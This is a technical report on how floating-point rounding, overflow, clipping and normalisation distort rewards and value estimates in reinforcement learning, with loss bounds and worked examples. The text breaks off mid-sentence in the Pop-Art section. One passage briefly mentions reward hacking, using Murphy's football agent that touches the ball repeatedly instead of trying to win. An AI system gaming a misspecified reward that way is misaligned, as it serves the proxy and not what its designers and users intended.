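# Numerical precision and representation limits in the rewards, specifications and value estimates of learned agents

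## How does a computer store a reward, and where can the stored number differ from the intended one?

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program, called an agent, by scoring what it does. Each score is a number called a reward, and training adjusts the agent so that it tends to collect more reward in future. Engineers have trained game players, robots and, more recently, language models this way. The reward stands in for something its designer wants, such as a robot that walks without falling.

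A computer stores each reward in a fixed number of bits, so it can represent only some values exactly and rounds the rest to a nearby one. Designers also simplify rewards by clipping extreme values, rounding scores to a few grades, or giving several different outcomes the same number. In either case, the agent may train on an objective that differs from the intended one. The difference is often too small to matter, but that depends on where in the calculation it arises, and therefore on how the agent uses its rewards.

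### Rewards, values and updates

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview of the field, describes the basic setting as a loop. The agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward. The agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that it picks action a in state s. Today the policy is usually a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions that uses numbers called weights, which change during training.

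Training aims at the return, the sum of rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps later adds about 0.35 to the return. The return is not known in advance, so many agents learn a value estimate, which predicts the return from a state, written V(s), or from taking a particular action in that state, written Q(s, a). One of Murphy's examples has three cells in a line, with a reward of 1 for stepping off one end into the goal. In the middle cell, at γ = 0.9, stepping towards the goal is worth 0.9 and stepping away is worth 0.729, because the agent has to come back. A greedy agent, which takes the action with the highest value, walks straight to the goal. At γ = 1 both steps are worth 1, so their values no longer show which route is shorter.

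A learned agent improves a value estimate by moving it towards a target. In its simplest form, the target is r + γQ(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action. The reward is often much smaller than the discounted estimate, so rounding their sum in a short number format can lose some or all of the reward.

The policy itself learns from the advantage, which measures how much better an action did than some baseline. Murphy defines it as Q(s, a) − V(s). In language-model training a whole answer can count as one action, and Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, write the advantage as the reward for the answer minus a baseline for the prompt, for instance the average reward of other answers to the same prompt. A policy-gradient update then changes the weights θ as follows:

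θ ← θ + η · A · ∇ log π(a | s)

The learning rate η is a small positive number and A is the advantage. The last factor, the gradient, gives the direction in which changing each weight raises the action's log-probability, and how fast it rises. The update makes the action more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. The oldest version of this method is called REINFORCE, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the name to an acronym for these factors: a nonnegative factor (the learning rate), an offset reinforcement (reward minus baseline) and a characteristic eligibility (the gradient). The reward enters the formula only through A, so if rounding doubles A, the step doubles too, and if rounding turns A into zero, the agent learns nothing from that action.

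### How floating-point numbers work

Nearly all of these quantities are floating-point numbers, the binary counterpart of scientific notation. A chemist writes 0.00031 as 3.1 × 10⁻⁴, and a computer does the same with powers of two. The common 32-bit format, FP32, has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. Bjorck, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Precision Reinforcement Learning*, give the value of such a pattern as

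(−1)ˢ × 2^(e−127) × 1.m

where s is the sign bit, e is the exponent field read as a whole number, and m stands for the fraction bits after the binary point. The number 10 is 1.25 × 2³, so its sign bit is 0, its exponent field holds 130, and its fraction bits begin 01 (one quarter) and continue with zeros.

Because the fraction has a fixed length, the spacing between neighbouring numbers grows with their size, doubling at every power of two. In FP32, the spacing is about 0.00000012 between 1 and 2, and it reaches 1 between 8,388,608 and 16,777,216. Above 16,777,216, FP32 cannot represent odd whole numbers.

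Shorter formats save memory and time but have a smaller range or coarser spacing. As Qi and colleagues explain, the two common 16-bit formats divide their bits differently. FP16 has five exponent bits and ten fraction bits, while BF16 has eight and seven, so BF16 has the same range as FP32 but spacing eight times as coarse as FP16's. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) describes two 8-bit formats. The table includes one of them, E4M3, which has four exponent bits and three fraction bits.

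| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest finite value | Spacing just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | about 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 0.0078 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |

When a result falls between two storable numbers, the computer normally stores the nearer one, so the error is at most half the gap between them. In an exact tie, it stores the one whose last fraction bit is 0. For example, BF16 stores 0.1 as 0.10009765625, because 0.1 has no finite binary expansion. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026), a study of how to test low-precision programs, gives the stored number as z(1 + ε), where z is the true result and |ε| is at most 2⁻²⁴ in FP32, 2⁻¹¹ in FP16, 2⁻⁸ (about 0.4 percent) in BF16 and 2⁻⁴ in E4M3. This bound does not hold for numbers very close to zero,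 where the exponent is already at its minimum.

An error of 0.4 percent in one reward rarely matters, but problems arise when a program then adds and subtracts the rounded numbers.

### Absorption and cancellation

Suppose an agent has a total score of 100,000,000 in FP32 and earns one more point. FP32 numbers of that size are 8 apart, so the computer rounds the true sum, 100,000,001, back to 100,000,000. This loss of a small addend is called absorption. Adding 4 points also leaves the total unchanged, because the sum is halfway between two FP32 numbers and here rounds down, while adding 5 points raises the total by 8. A program that counts single points from zero in FP32 stops increasing even earlier, at 16,777,216.

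In BF16 the same thing happens with numbers of ordinary size. The spacing between BF16 values around 10 is 0.0625, so if a bonus of 0.01 is added to a reward of 10, the result rounds back to 10 and the bonus is lost. FP16, with its finer spacing, stores 10.0078 and keeps most of the bonus. The order of operations also matters. A program that adds a hundred such bonuses to a BF16 total of 10, one at a time, ends at 10 instead of 11. If it first sums the bonuses in FP32 and then adds the result to the total, it ends at 11.

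Cancellation occurs when a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Their correct leading digits cancel, leaving largely earlier rounding errors. Suppose the reward is 10.04 and the baseline is 10.02. The true advantage is 0.02, but BF16 stores the two numbers as 10.0625 and 10, and their difference is 0.0625, about three times too large. With a reward of 10.02 and a baseline of 10.01, both numbers become 10 and the advantage is zero. In both cases the subtraction is exact, and the error comes from rounding the inputs. Shi explains that the rounding error of a sum grows with the size of its terms, while the result can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the relative error has no upper limit. Advantages are differences of this kind, so they are more vulnerable to rounding error than the rewards used to compute them.

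### Overflow, underflow and wrapping

A return can also be too large for its format, which is called overflow. In FP16, a return of 70,000 becomes infinity. If the program then subtracts one infinity from another, for instance to compute an advantage, it gets NaN, a special bit pattern that means "not a number". Any sum or average that includes a NaN is also NaN, so one bad reward can spread through a batch of training data and into every weight.

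Unlike floating-point numbers, integers on ordinary hardware wrap around when they overflow. The largest signed 32-bit integer is 2,147,483,647, and adding 1 to it gives −2,147,483,648. An integer score that wraps therefore turns the best result so far into the worst possible one, and checks for infinity or NaN won't catch the error because the result is a valid integer. Floating-point faults can also go unnoticed, as Bjorck and colleagues warn, because they do not necessarily crash the program.

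In E4M3, the result of an overflow depends on the software. The format has no code for infinity because its designers used most of the bit patterns normally reserved for infinity and NaN ("not a number") to extend its range. *Golden Ruler* (Vasilev, 2026) compares two conventions for storing 1,000 in this format. One gives 448, the format's largest value, and the other, used in a Google library, gives NaN. The industry specification permits both. A reward of 1,000 could therefore become a smaller reward on one machine and invalidate the calculations that use it on another.

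At the opposite end of the range, a result too close to zero is stored as zero, which is called underflow. Discounting easily causes this. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 2,000 steps ahead has a discounted value of about 0.0000000019. The smallest positive number in FP16 is about 0.00000006, so a program that stores the discounted reward in FP16 stores zero. In exact arithmetic, an agent with no other reward to gain would still have a reason to pursue this one.

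### From the designer's intention to the action

These faults can occur at several points between what a designer wants and what an agent does. For example, the designer of a delivery robot might want it to deliver parcels and, much less importantly, to avoid scraping the walls.

The intended reward first loses detail when the designer writes it down. The specification might give 10 for a delivery and a bonus of 0.01 if a contact sensor stays silent, so a light brush and a hard knock would forfeit the same 0.01. Further steps in the specification can discard more detail. Reward clipping, for example, replaces every reward outside a fixed range with the nearest end of that range, so a range from −1 to 1 would turn both 10 and 10.01 into 1.

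Next the program computes the reward and stores it. Most training programs are written in Python, which calculates in 64 bits by default and represents 10.01 accurately to about fifteen digits. The program then usually copies the result into a shorter format. FP32 preserves the bonus, but BF16, as above, rounds the reward to 10.

Suppose the stored reward is in FP32 but the value estimates are in BF16, and the robot's future deliveries are worth an estimated 1,200 after discounting. Near 1,200, adjacent BF16 numbers are 8 apart. The target is 1,210.01 for a careful delivery and 1,210 for a careless one, and both round to 1,208. The bonus for care is lost, and the delivery itself adds 8 instead of 10. Rounding can also change the discount factor. BF16 has no number between 0.99609375 and 1, so a γ of 0.999 rounds to exactly 1. In Murphy's line of cells, that removes the preference for the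 shorter route.

The agent then updates its weights. If half of the robot's deliveries are careful, the average reward is 10.005 and a careful delivery has an advantage of 0.005. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a gradient of 1, the weight should rise by 0.0000005. An FP32 weight of 1 increases by roughly that amount. A BF16 weight of 1 stays the same, because it would take a step of about 0.004 to round it up to the next number BF16 can store.

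The last step is choosing an action. A greedy agent picks the action with the highest value estimate. If rounding has made the top two estimates equal, the program applies its tie-breaking rule, which is often to take the first action on the list. Language models instead draw each word at random according to the policy's probabilities. They can have a separate problem, called the training–inference mismatch, in which the sampling program and the training program compute different probabilities from the same weights.

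The robot is an invented case, and few engineers would keep all of these numbers in BF16, since mixing formats is common. Shi calls the list of places where a program rounds, and the format it rounds to at each one, a "precision plan". Shi's typical example is a program that reads its inputs in BF16, does its sums in FP32 and stores the result in BF16. To work out which of these losses occurred, a reader therefore needs to know the formats of the reward, the value target, the advantage and the weights, not just that the agent was trained "in BF16".

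### Arithmetic errors, discarded information and misdirected rewards

An agent may behave badly because its reward was wrong for reasons unrelated to numerical precision. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that receives extra reward for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. The designer has rewarded the wrong thing, and a computer with unlimited precision would train the same agent. Murphy uses the term reward hacking for the general problem, in which an agent maximises a misspecified reward and the result is not what the user wanted. Reward hacking has a large literature of its own and is outside the scope of this report.

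A stored reward can differ from the intended one because of an arithmetic error or because the chosen representation discards information. In an arithmetic error, the computed result differs from the correct one, as when 10 + 0.01 is rounded to 10. More digits or a better order of operations can fix this. A representation discards information when, for example, a designer scores computer programs as pass or fail, and a program that passes nine tests out of ten gets 0, the same as one that passes none. The computer stores that 0 exactly, so switching to FP64 would not help. A finer score would distinguish the two programs, but the designer may not want one. If a program that almost works is of no use to anyone, pass or fail is the intended objective.

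In practice the two kinds overlap. A designer may clip rewards because large ones would overflow, in which case an arithmetic limit has forced a choice of representation. Overflow can also have the effect of a clip. Under the E4M3 convention that stores 1,000 as 448, the learner receives 448 for every larger reward, although the specification sets no such ceiling.

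## How much can a small rounding error change what an agent does?

A rounding error changes an agent's behaviour only if it changes which action the agent prefers. This depends mainly on how far into the future the agent adds up rewards and how close its options are in value. The first alone is enough to set an upper limit on the damage, even if nothing else is known about the task.

### Bounds on the loss

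Suppose rounding shifts every reward by at most δ. The discounted return of any policy then shifts by at most

δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ)

Training on the rounded rewards finds, at best, the policy that is best for those rewards. Call it B, and call the policy that is best for the intended rewards A. Rounding can make A look worse than it is by at most δ/(1 − γ), and it can make B look better than it is by the same amount. Since B came out ahead on the rounded rewards, its true value falls short of A's by at most the sum of the two:

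loss ≤ 2δ/(1 − γ)

For rewards between 8 and 16, BF16 rounding is off by at most 0.03125. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent that acts on the rounded rewards therefore loses at most 6.25 in discounted return, while an agent that earns 10 per step has a return of 1,000. The loss reaches 6.25 only if rounding lowers every reward along the better policy by the maximum and raises every reward along the policy the agent chooses by the maximum. If rounding only lowers rewards, and by no more than the same maximum, the bound is half as large.

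Errors in value estimates need a separate argument. Suppose each estimate V̂(s) lies within ε of the true optimal value, and in every state the agent takes the action with the highest expected r + γV̂(s′). Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that this agent loses at most

2γε/(1 − γ)

compared with an optimal one. Their proof looks at the state where the loss is largest and calls that loss L. The optimal action there is a, but the agent picks b, because on its estimates b looks at least as good. The estimates can overstate b by γε and understate a by γε, so in truth b is worse than a by at most 2γε. The agent then moves to another state, where its further loss is at most L, discounted by γ. Hence L ≤ 2γε + γL, which rearranges to the bound.

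Singh and Yee also show that if the rewards in the agent's calculation are off by up to α as well, the numerator becomes 2γε + 2α. If the agent learns action values Q(s, a) directly, their bound is 2ε/(1 − γ), because the error then affects the whole action value and not just its discounted part.

The loss reaches the bound in a small example. An agent in a waiting room can leave for a reward of 0, after which nothing more happens, or stay for another step and receive a reward of −0.0198. Leaving is better, and both states have a true value of zero. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the value estimate is 0.01 too high for the waiting room and 0.01 too low for the outside. Leaving and staying then have the same estimated value, −0.0099 (for staying, −0.0198 + 0.0099). If the program breaks the tie in favour of staying, the agent stays forever and loses a discounted total of 1.98, which is exactly 2γε/(1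 − γ). The example needs errors of the largest allowed size, with opposite signs on the two options, in a state to which the agent keeps returning. Most tasks don't combine all of these conditions, so actual losses are usually much smaller than the bound.

The table below applies the bound to rewards between 0 and 1, for which no return exceeds 1/(1 − γ). Here ε is the largest error from rounding a finished value estimate once.

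| γ | Largest return | ε in FP32 | Loss bound in FP32 | ε in BF16 | Loss bound in BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.0000005 | 0.000009 | 0.031 | 0.56 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.000004 | 0.0008 | 0.25 | 49.5 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.00003 | 0.06 | 2 | 3,996 |
| 0.99999 | 100,000 | 0.004 | 781 | 256 | 51 million |

The last two BF16 bounds are larger than the largest possible return, so they guarantee nothing. Each tenfold increase in the horizon raises the bound nearly a hundredfold, because the values grow and are rounded more coarsely, and the agent can repeat its mistake over more steps. An agent that trains entirely in 16 bits also rounds its weights and gradients, and the table doesn't include those errors.

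Singh and Yee point out that an agent can fail at its task even when it loses little value. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 100 steps away, then at γ = 0.9 reaching the goal is worth about 0.000027 at the start, so an agent that never sets off loses only that much. Singh and Yee advise designers to choose rewards and discount factors so that the agent still learns the important behaviour when its numbers are slightly off.

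### The action gap

The action gap is the difference in value between the best action in a state and the second best. If both values are off by at most ε, the best can be ε too low and the second best ε too high, so their order stays the same as long as ε is less than half the gap. A larger error can reverse the order, but it may not, since both values may be off in the same direction.

In Murphy's line of three cells, the two steps from the middle cell are worth 0.9 and 0.729 at γ = 0.9. Even the 8-bit format E4M3 keeps these values in order, storing them as 0.875 and 0.75, because its rounding error in this range is at most 0.03125, which is less than half the gap between them (0.0855). But at γ = 0.99 the values are 0.99 and about 0.970, and E4M3 stores both as 1, so the agent's choice depends on its tie-breaking rule.

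Rounding two finished numbers to the same format can make them equal but can't reverse their order, because the larger number never rounds to a lower value than the smaller one does. Their order can reverse only if they pick up different errors earlier, for instance inside the neural network that computes them. When errors of at most ε reverse a choice, the true values differed by at most 2ε, so a single mistake loses at most 2ε in value. Rounding is therefore most likely to change decisions that matter little, and the large losses in the table come from repeating a small mistake many times.

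### Long horizons

Suppose an agent earns a reward near 1 at every step and uses γ = 0.99999, so its values are near 1/(1 − γ) = 100,000. FP16 cannot hold numbers that large. BF16 can, but its numbers are 512 apart at that size, so adding a reward of 1 changes nothing, and two states whose values differ by several hundred can have the same stored value. In FP32 the spacing is 0.0078, which is small enough to preserve the reward of 1 but would lose a bonus of 0.003.

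Rounding the discount factor also introduces an error. The FP32 number nearest to 0.99999 is about 0.999989986, which makes a reward of 1 per step worth about 99,864 instead of 100,000. This shift of 136 is far larger than the spacing between FP32 numbers of that size, but it is nearly the same in every state, so it seldom changes which action the agent chooses.

Rescaling the rewards solves only part of the problem. *Meta-Value Learning* (Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville, 2023) trains one network on many discount factors at once, so it multiplies rewards by 1 − γ to keep the values in the same range as the original rewards for every discount factor. This also prevents the overflow in FP16. But it shrinks the differences between action values by the same factor as the values themselves, and floating-point precision is relative to size, so two values that BF16 could not distinguish before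 will generally still be indistinguishable. Some designers instead compress large values with a nonlinear function, which can alter the objective.

### Reward centering

Most of a value near 100,000 is the same in every state and says nothing about which action to take. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, propose removing this common part by subtracting the average reward from every reward. They start from a decomposition that goes back to work by the mathematician David Blackwell in 1962:

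V(s) = r̄/(1 − γ) + Ṽ(s)

Here r̄ is the average reward per step under the policy, and Ṽ(s) is the centred value, the discounted sum of rewards after subtracting r̄ from each. As γ approaches 1, the first term grows without limit, while the second converges to a finite number, which is how much more than the average the agent collects when it starts from s.

Naik and colleagues illustrate this with a cycle of three states, A to B to C and back to A. The step from A to B gives a reward of 3 and the other steps give 0, so the average reward is 1 per step. At γ = 0.99, the ordinary values of A, B and C are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99, and the centred values are 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. At γ = 0.999, the ordinary values are about 1,001, 999 and 1,000, and BF16 stores all three as 1,000. The centred values stay near 1, −1 and 0 and remain easily distinguishable in BF16.

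The agent does not know the average reward in advance, so it keeps a running estimate R̄, moves it a little towards each new reward, and learns from R − R̄ instead of R. An error of k in the estimate leaves an offset of k/(1 − γ) in every value. This happened in one test where the agent learned about one policy while following another that visited the higher-reward states more often. The estimate settled near 0.5 when the correct figure was 0.25, which at γ = 0.99 leaves an offset of 25. A second method adjusts the estimate using the error in the value prediction instead of the reward alone, and its estimate was much closer to 0.25.

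Their main experiment uses a queue of jobs. At each step the agent admits or rejects a job, earning 1, 2, 4 or 8 for admitting it, depending on its priority, and nothing for rejecting it. The agent uses Q-learning, a standard method for learning action values. Without centering, its performance deteriorated as the discount factor γ approached 1. With centering, it performed at least as well as without it at every discount factor they tried. Late in training at γ = 0.999, the learned values had a typical size of 1,434 without centering and 0.51 with it. The uncentered values were probably only about halfway to their final size. At γ = 0.99 their typical size was 268, which implies an average reward of about 2.7 and therefore values near 2,700 at γ = 0.999.

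They then added a constant between −8 and 8 to every reward, which does not change the ranking of policies in a task that never ends. The constant greatly affected how fast the uncentred agent learned but barely changed the centred agent's behaviour. Similar patterns appeared in simulated puck-pushing, pendulum and fruit-catching tasks, some with neural networks. A follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025), found that centering improved or maintained the performance of every algorithm it tested, on simulated robots and Atari games. Naik and colleagues were studying how fast agents learn, not number formats. It follows from the arithmetic that centering also helps in short formats, and a direct comparison across formats would show by how much.

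Centering, which subtracts the average reward from every reward, is unsafe for tasks that end. Naik and colleagues give the example of a maze where the agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the exit. The average reward is −1, so centering makes every reward zero, and an agent that wanders forever scores as well as one that goes straight to the exit.

### Short time steps

Each action matters less when an agent acts more often. If a robot chooses a new motor command every tenth of a second, a bad command runs for a tenth of a second before the robot can replace it. If the robot chooses one every thousandth of a second, it can correct the mistake almost at once, so good and bad commands have nearly the same value.

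Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, turn this into a theorem. Let δt be the length of a step, and scale the reward and the discount factor so that they describe the same task at every step length. During one step, the action changes the reward by an amount proportional to δt and moves the state by an amount proportional to δt. If values vary smoothly from state to state, the future return also changes only in proportion to δt, so

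Q(s, a) = V(s) + O(δt)

where O(δt) stands for a term that shrinks at least in proportion to δt. In the limit, Q equals V for every action and no longer contains any information about which action is better. If the error in a learned Q is much larger than δt, the ranking of actions is likely to be wrong.

Suppose a state is worth 10 and the better of two actions gains 1 per second over the other. At ten actions per second the gap between their values is 0.1, and at a hundred it is 0.01. BF16 numbers near 10 are 0.0625 apart, so at a hundred actions per second the two values will usually round to the same number. FP32 would separate them up to roughly a million actions per second. As the action rate rises, the neural network's approximation errors will normally hide the gap long before FP32 rounding does.

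The repair is older than deep learning. Baird (1993), in *Advantage Updating*, a technical report from a US Air Force laboratory, proposed learning the value of the state and the advantage of each action as separate quantities. Tallec and colleagues write the advantage per unit of time as

A(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / δt

which tends to a useful, action-dependent number as δt shrinks. Baird tested the idea on a linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem with a known solution. With long steps and no noise, advantage updating learned slightly faster than Q-learning. With noise or short steps, it was faster by a factor of more than 100,000. Harmon, Baird and Klopf, in *Advantage Updating Applied to a Differential Game*, later found that it converged at every step length they tried, whereas Q-learning failed to converge when the steps became small.

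Tallec and colleagues built a version that uses one neural network to output V and another to output the advantage. They also scale the learning rate in proportion to δt. If the learning rate shrinks faster than δt, the weights stay at their initial values in the limit as δt approaches zero. If it shrinks more slowly, the weights can grow without bound. They compared their method with DDPG, a widely used relative of Q-learning for continuous actions, on five simulated control tasks with five runs each. Their method remained stable across step lengths on three tasks, which were a pendulum, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant". With short steps, DDPG performed worse on the ant and the running "half-cheetah" and was less stable on the pendulum. On a cart balancing a pole, the results were too noisy to show any difference. The new method was not clearly stable on the half-cheetah either.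 The researchers suggest that this task breaks their smoothness assumption because the robot can settle into very different gaits, such as sliding on its back.

Storing the advantage separately does not remove every rounding problem. To train the advantage estimate, the program subtracts the value of one state from the discounted value of the next and divides by δt. Subtracting two nearly equal values causes cancellation, and dividing by a small δt magnifies the error. With values near 100 and a step of 0.001 seconds, rounding the two values can shift the result by up to about 0.008 in FP32 and up to about 500 in BF16. A program that stores its advantages in a short format still needs to do this subtraction in a longer one.

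More recent theory suggests that short steps can make the policy more sensitive. In *Discretization Error from Regularized Reinforcement Learning to Continuous-Time Stochastic Control*, Pham, Zhang and Zhu (2026) study agents that act at intervals of h in a world that changes continuously and at random. For a fixed amount of deliberate randomness in the policy, their bound on the loss from acting at intervals shrinks almost in proportion to h. But their bound on how sharply the best policy varies from one state to the next grows like 1/√h, so a step a hundred times shorter permits a change ten times sharper. A small error in the measured state could then produce a larger change in the action. This need not reduce the reward much, because two policies can differ widely from state to state and still perform about equally well. Pham and colleagues compare policies by their values for this reason.

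### When errors add up and when they cancel

The bound 2δ/(1 − γ) is for the worst case, in which all the errors point in the most harmful direction. Errors that vary in sign partly cancel. Suppose a program rounds a million rewards to the nearest 0.01 and then sums them exactly. Each reward is off by at most 0.005, so the total is off by at most 5,000. If the errors are independent and spread evenly between −0.005 and 0.005, their variances add, so the typical error of a sum of n rewards is √n times that of one reward. Here that is 1,000 × 0.0029, or about 2.9.

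Errors of the same sign still add up to more than independent errors when rewards are discounted. With a discount factor γ, errors of the same sign and size δ add up to δ/(1 − γ), while independent errors with standard deviation σ give the return a standard deviation of σ/√(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.99999, the two multipliers are 100,000 and about 224.

Rounding errors add up when they all go in the same direction. In *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Shen and colleagues (2022) study agents that track their total reward so far to control the risk of a bad outcome. To make the number of possible totals finite, they round every reward up to a multiple of a small number η. After T steps, the tracked total can be too high by almost Tη. Their theorem bounds the resulting loss by η, but they recommend setting η to the tolerable error divided by T, which is the right choice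 if the loss can grow to Tη. A designer who copies the method should use this smaller value of η.

Rounding to the nearest storable number can also produce errors that all have the same sign, because the same input always gives the same error. For example, BF16 stores 0.1 slightly too high, so an agent that earns 0.1 a million times gets a total about 98 too high, even if the program adds without error. The √n estimate applies when rewards vary enough that some round up and others round down, which may not happen in a task with three or four fixed reward values.

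A constant reward error per step is harmless in a task that never ends, because it adds the same amount to every policy's value, but it changes the value of finishing early if the task can end. For example, a penalty of 0.004 per step rounds to zero at two decimal places, which leaves the agent no reason to finish quickly unless future rewards are discounted.

### Stopping too early

When a designer knows all the rules of the environment, a program can compute values without trial and error. One method, value iteration, starts from a guess for each state's value, often zero, then replaces it with the best available sum of the reward and the discounted value of what follows. It repeats this for all states until the values settle. According to *Sound Value Iteration* (2018), PRISM and Storm, two programs that engineers use to check the reliability of systems with random behaviour, use this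 method by default. Such programs typically stop when the values change by less than a chosen threshold between passes.

Value estimates can be far from the true values even when they barely change between passes. With discounting, each pass changes the values by at most γ times as much as the pass before. So if the largest change in a pass is Δ, the values before that pass were within Δ/(1 − γ) of the true ones. Singh and Yee use this bound to estimate ε when the true values are unknown. At γ = 0.99999, if the largest change is 0.001, the error can be as large as 100.

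Rounding can make the change between passes exactly zero while the value is still far from correct. Suppose the reward is again 1 per step with γ = 0.99999, and a program starts from zero and rounds each new value to BF16. The value rises by 1 per pass until it reaches 256, where the spacing between BF16 numbers widens to 2. The next result, 256.997, rounds back to 256, so the program stops there. The true value is 100,000. In FP32, with the discount factor kept in higher precision, the same loop stops near 99,609.

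Without discounting, the stopping rule can fail even in exact arithmetic. Suppose that in each second a machine has a one-in-ten-million chance of finishing its job and an equal chance of breaking down. The probability that it eventually finishes is 0.5. Value iteration starts from 0 and gives 0.0000001 after the first pass. If the threshold is 0.000001, the program stops there and reports that the machine almost never finishes. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) notes that no known stopping rule of this kind guarantees a bound on the error for properties without a time limit. For average rewards, *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) gives a counterexample to two more elaborate rules. Both rules stop the program by the third pass, however small the threshold, and neither ensures that the answer is close to the true one.

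Interval iteration avoids this by approaching the answer from both sides. One sequence starts at a value that is certainly too low and the other at one that is certainly too high. The true value lies between them, and the program stops only when they are close enough. For the machine above, the first pass gives 0.0000001 and 0.9999999, and the program needs about 69 million passes to bring the two within 0.000001 of each other. The method also requires that value iteration have only one possible end point. If an agent can loop in place forever without penalty, for example, the upper sequence may never come down, and the program has to remove such loops first.

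Later methods try to get the same guarantee with less computation. *Sound Value Iteration* computes the probability of reaching the target within k steps and the probability that the target is still reachable after k steps, and derives both bounds from these. *Optimistic Value Iteration* notes that ordinary value iteration already gives good answers in most published cases, so it takes that answer and tries to prove it correct, retrying if the proof fails. Some models remain slow, and *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) notes that it is easy to construct ones in which value iteration needs exponential time to reach a given precision. *Value iteration with stopping criterion* (2026) still compares successive passes but lets the threshold depend on the state, the discount factor and the number of passes so far, and gives conditions that ensure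 the program eventually stops.

Interval iteration is only safe if rounding doesn't push a bound past the true value. Ordinary rounding can leave the lower sequence slightly too high or the upper one slightly too low. Directed rounding prevents this by rounding every operation in the lower sequence down and every operation in the upper sequence up. The usual floating-point standard provides both modes. In the BF16 example, the lower sequence then stops at 128, and an upper sequence that starts at 100,352 stays there. The resulting interval is far too wide to be useful, but it contains the true value, 100,000, and the user can tell from its width that BF16 is too coarse for the calculation. In FP32 the two sequences stop at about 99,219 and 100,781.

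## What do clipping, squashing and fixed ranges do to the objective?

Rounding to a short format changes a reward by a small fraction of its size. Designers sometimes make much larger changes on purpose, because a neural network trains badly when the numbers it must predict are very large or vary widely in size. In Atari video games, a common test for learning agents, a point in Pong is worth 1, while a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. Larger prediction errors cause larger changes to the network's weights, so a learning rate that works for Pong is far too high for Ms. Pac-Man, and one that works for Ms. Pac-Man hardly changes the weights in Pong.

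Gradients differ between games by even more than scores do. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues showed in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) that doubling a network's targets doubles the updates to its last layer but quadruples the updates to the layers below. The error and the last layer's weights both double, and the error is multiplied by those weights as it passes back to the lower layers. The researchers trained an agent on 57 Atari games with the raw rewards and recorded the size of the gradient. Even without the most extreme 5 percent of games, its typical size varied between games by a factor of more than a million.

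Designers who want one program for all games therefore bring the numbers into a common range. They can compress the reward, the prediction error or the value estimate, and their choice affects whether the best policy remains the best.

### Reward clipping

DQN (deep Q-network), a 2015 program that learned many Atari games using the same settings for each, clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1. Its early variants also clipped rewards this way.

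In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 25 points, according to van Hasselt and colleagues. Suppose the agent has time either to eat ten pellets for 250 points or to catch one ghost for 1,600. The ghost is much better, but after clipping, each reward counts as 1. The pellets then bring 10 and the ghost brings 1, so the agent eats the pellets. It maximises the number of rewards and ignores their size. Clipping can also hide a loss. An agent that gains 1 point twice and then loses 100 is down 98 points, but its clipped total is +1.

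*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a bowling game with a single throw. Knocking down one pin and knocking down all ten both earn a clipped reward of 1, so any policy that always knocks down at least one pin is optimal under the clipped reward.

Clipping is harmless if all rewards already lie inside the range, as in Pong. It is also harmless if every nonzero reward has the same size, because clipping then only divides the rewards by a constant. In other games, clipping may change which policy is best. The error bounds for rounding are of little help here, since clipping can change a single reward by 1,599.

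### Pop-Art

Van Hasselt and colleagues replaced the clip with a method they call Pop-Art. The program keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the value targets, and the network learns the normalised target

(Y − μ) / σ

where Y is the original target. To get a value in points, the program multiplies the network's output by σ and adds μ.

Whenever μ and σ change, however, all the value estimates change with them, including those that were already correct. Suppose μ is 50, σ is 10 and the network outputs 2 for some state, which means 70 points. If new data then raise μ to 60 and σ to 20, the same output means 100. Pop-Art prevents this by adjusting the last layer's weights w and offset b at the same moment:

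w_new = (σ/σ_new) · w

b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new) / σ_new

The output falls from 2 to 0.5, and 20 × 0.5 + 60 is still 70. In a small test, a network had to output the values of binary numbers up to 1,023, but every thousandth example was 65,535. Normalising the targets without this correction meant that each large example spoiled the predictions for the small ones. The errors were much smaller with the correction.

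Pop-Art doesn't change which policy is best. It subtracts the same offset from every target and divides by the same positive scale, which preserves the ranking of the actions. This also holds when outcomes are random, because averaging the normalised targets gives the same result as normalising their average.

The method is prone to cancellation, however, because the program computes σ² as the average squared target minus μ². If the targets average 10,000 with a standard deviation of 1, FP32 stores both terms as 100,000,000, so the computed σ is zero and the program divides by it. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest setting a minimum for σ² to avoid such problems.

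With the clip, the typical gradient still varied between games by a factor of almost 10,000. With Pop-Art and no clip, it varied by a factor of about 20. Overall performance hardly changed. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games, and the median difference was 0.4 percent of the gap between random and human play. But scores in single games changed a great deal:

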